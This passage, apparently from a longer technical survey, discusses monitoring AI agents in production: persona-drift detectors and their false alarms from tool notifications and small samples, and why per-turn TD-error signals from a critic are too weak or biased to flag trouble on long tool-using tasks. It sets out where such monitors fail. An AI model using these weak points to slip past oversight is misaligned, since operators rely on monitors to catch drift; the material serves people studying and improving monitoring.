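*Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation in which its monitor passed all 10 normal agents and flagged all 7 with artificial drift. The drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold. With a different baseline calculation, three of the normal agents would have triggered a lower-level warning.

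*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that compares text with examples of good and bad behaviour to find when agents in production depart from an intended persona. In real use, automatic messages such as tool notifications set off false alerts because the software treated them like user input. Filtering them out removed an estimated 80% of false alerts in the developers' own sessions. An external success scorer could also mistake automatic messages for user input.

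Small samples cause further false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several detectors on ordinary machine-learning models for 30 days without any change in the data. The population stability index, a popular measure, raised an alarm almost every day when batches had fewer than about 200 samples. An agent that spends hours on each task may take weeks to complete 200 tasks.

### Tasks with dozens of tool calls

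The accuracy figures above come from single answers, dialogues and fairly short chains of tool calls. Longer tasks don't automatically provide more evidence, because each still has only one final result.

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, without discounting, the variance of the outcome is at most 0.25. With an exact critic, the variances of the TD errors add up to this variance, regardless of the number of steps. If a variance of 0.25 is spread evenly over 64 turns, the typical TD error is √(0.25/64), or about 0.06 per turn. Probe errors that fluctuate by 0.1 from turn to turn would hide TD errors of this size. Real surprises may be easier to detect if they are concentrated in a few turns, such as when the agent deletes a file it needs.

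Estimating such small errors from repeated completions would also take a lot of computation. At a success rate near 50%, the operator would need about 128 completions from every turn just to make the sampling noise as small as the typical error. Each completion would have to start from a restored copy of the agent's environment. The operator can restore a sandbox, but can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

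Wei and colleagues' terminal agents, which took 26 to 30 turns on average, provide indirect evidence about longer tasks. The better results with small batches suggest that the critic's predictions contained useful information, at least when the critic had access to the hidden tests.

Their other experiments give a reason to distrust the predictions made between the start and end of a task. PPO has a setting that controls how much it relies on the critic's later predictions rather than the final result. On mathematics problems, the version that relied most on later predictions fell behind GRPO once each update used 1,024 attempts or more, while the versions that relied on them less kept up. Large batches average out noise but not bias, so the later predictions, which TD errors also depend on, were probably biased. Comparing the final result with the opening prediction avoids the bias in the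 later predictions, but on a task that takes hours, this can't be done until the agent has finished.
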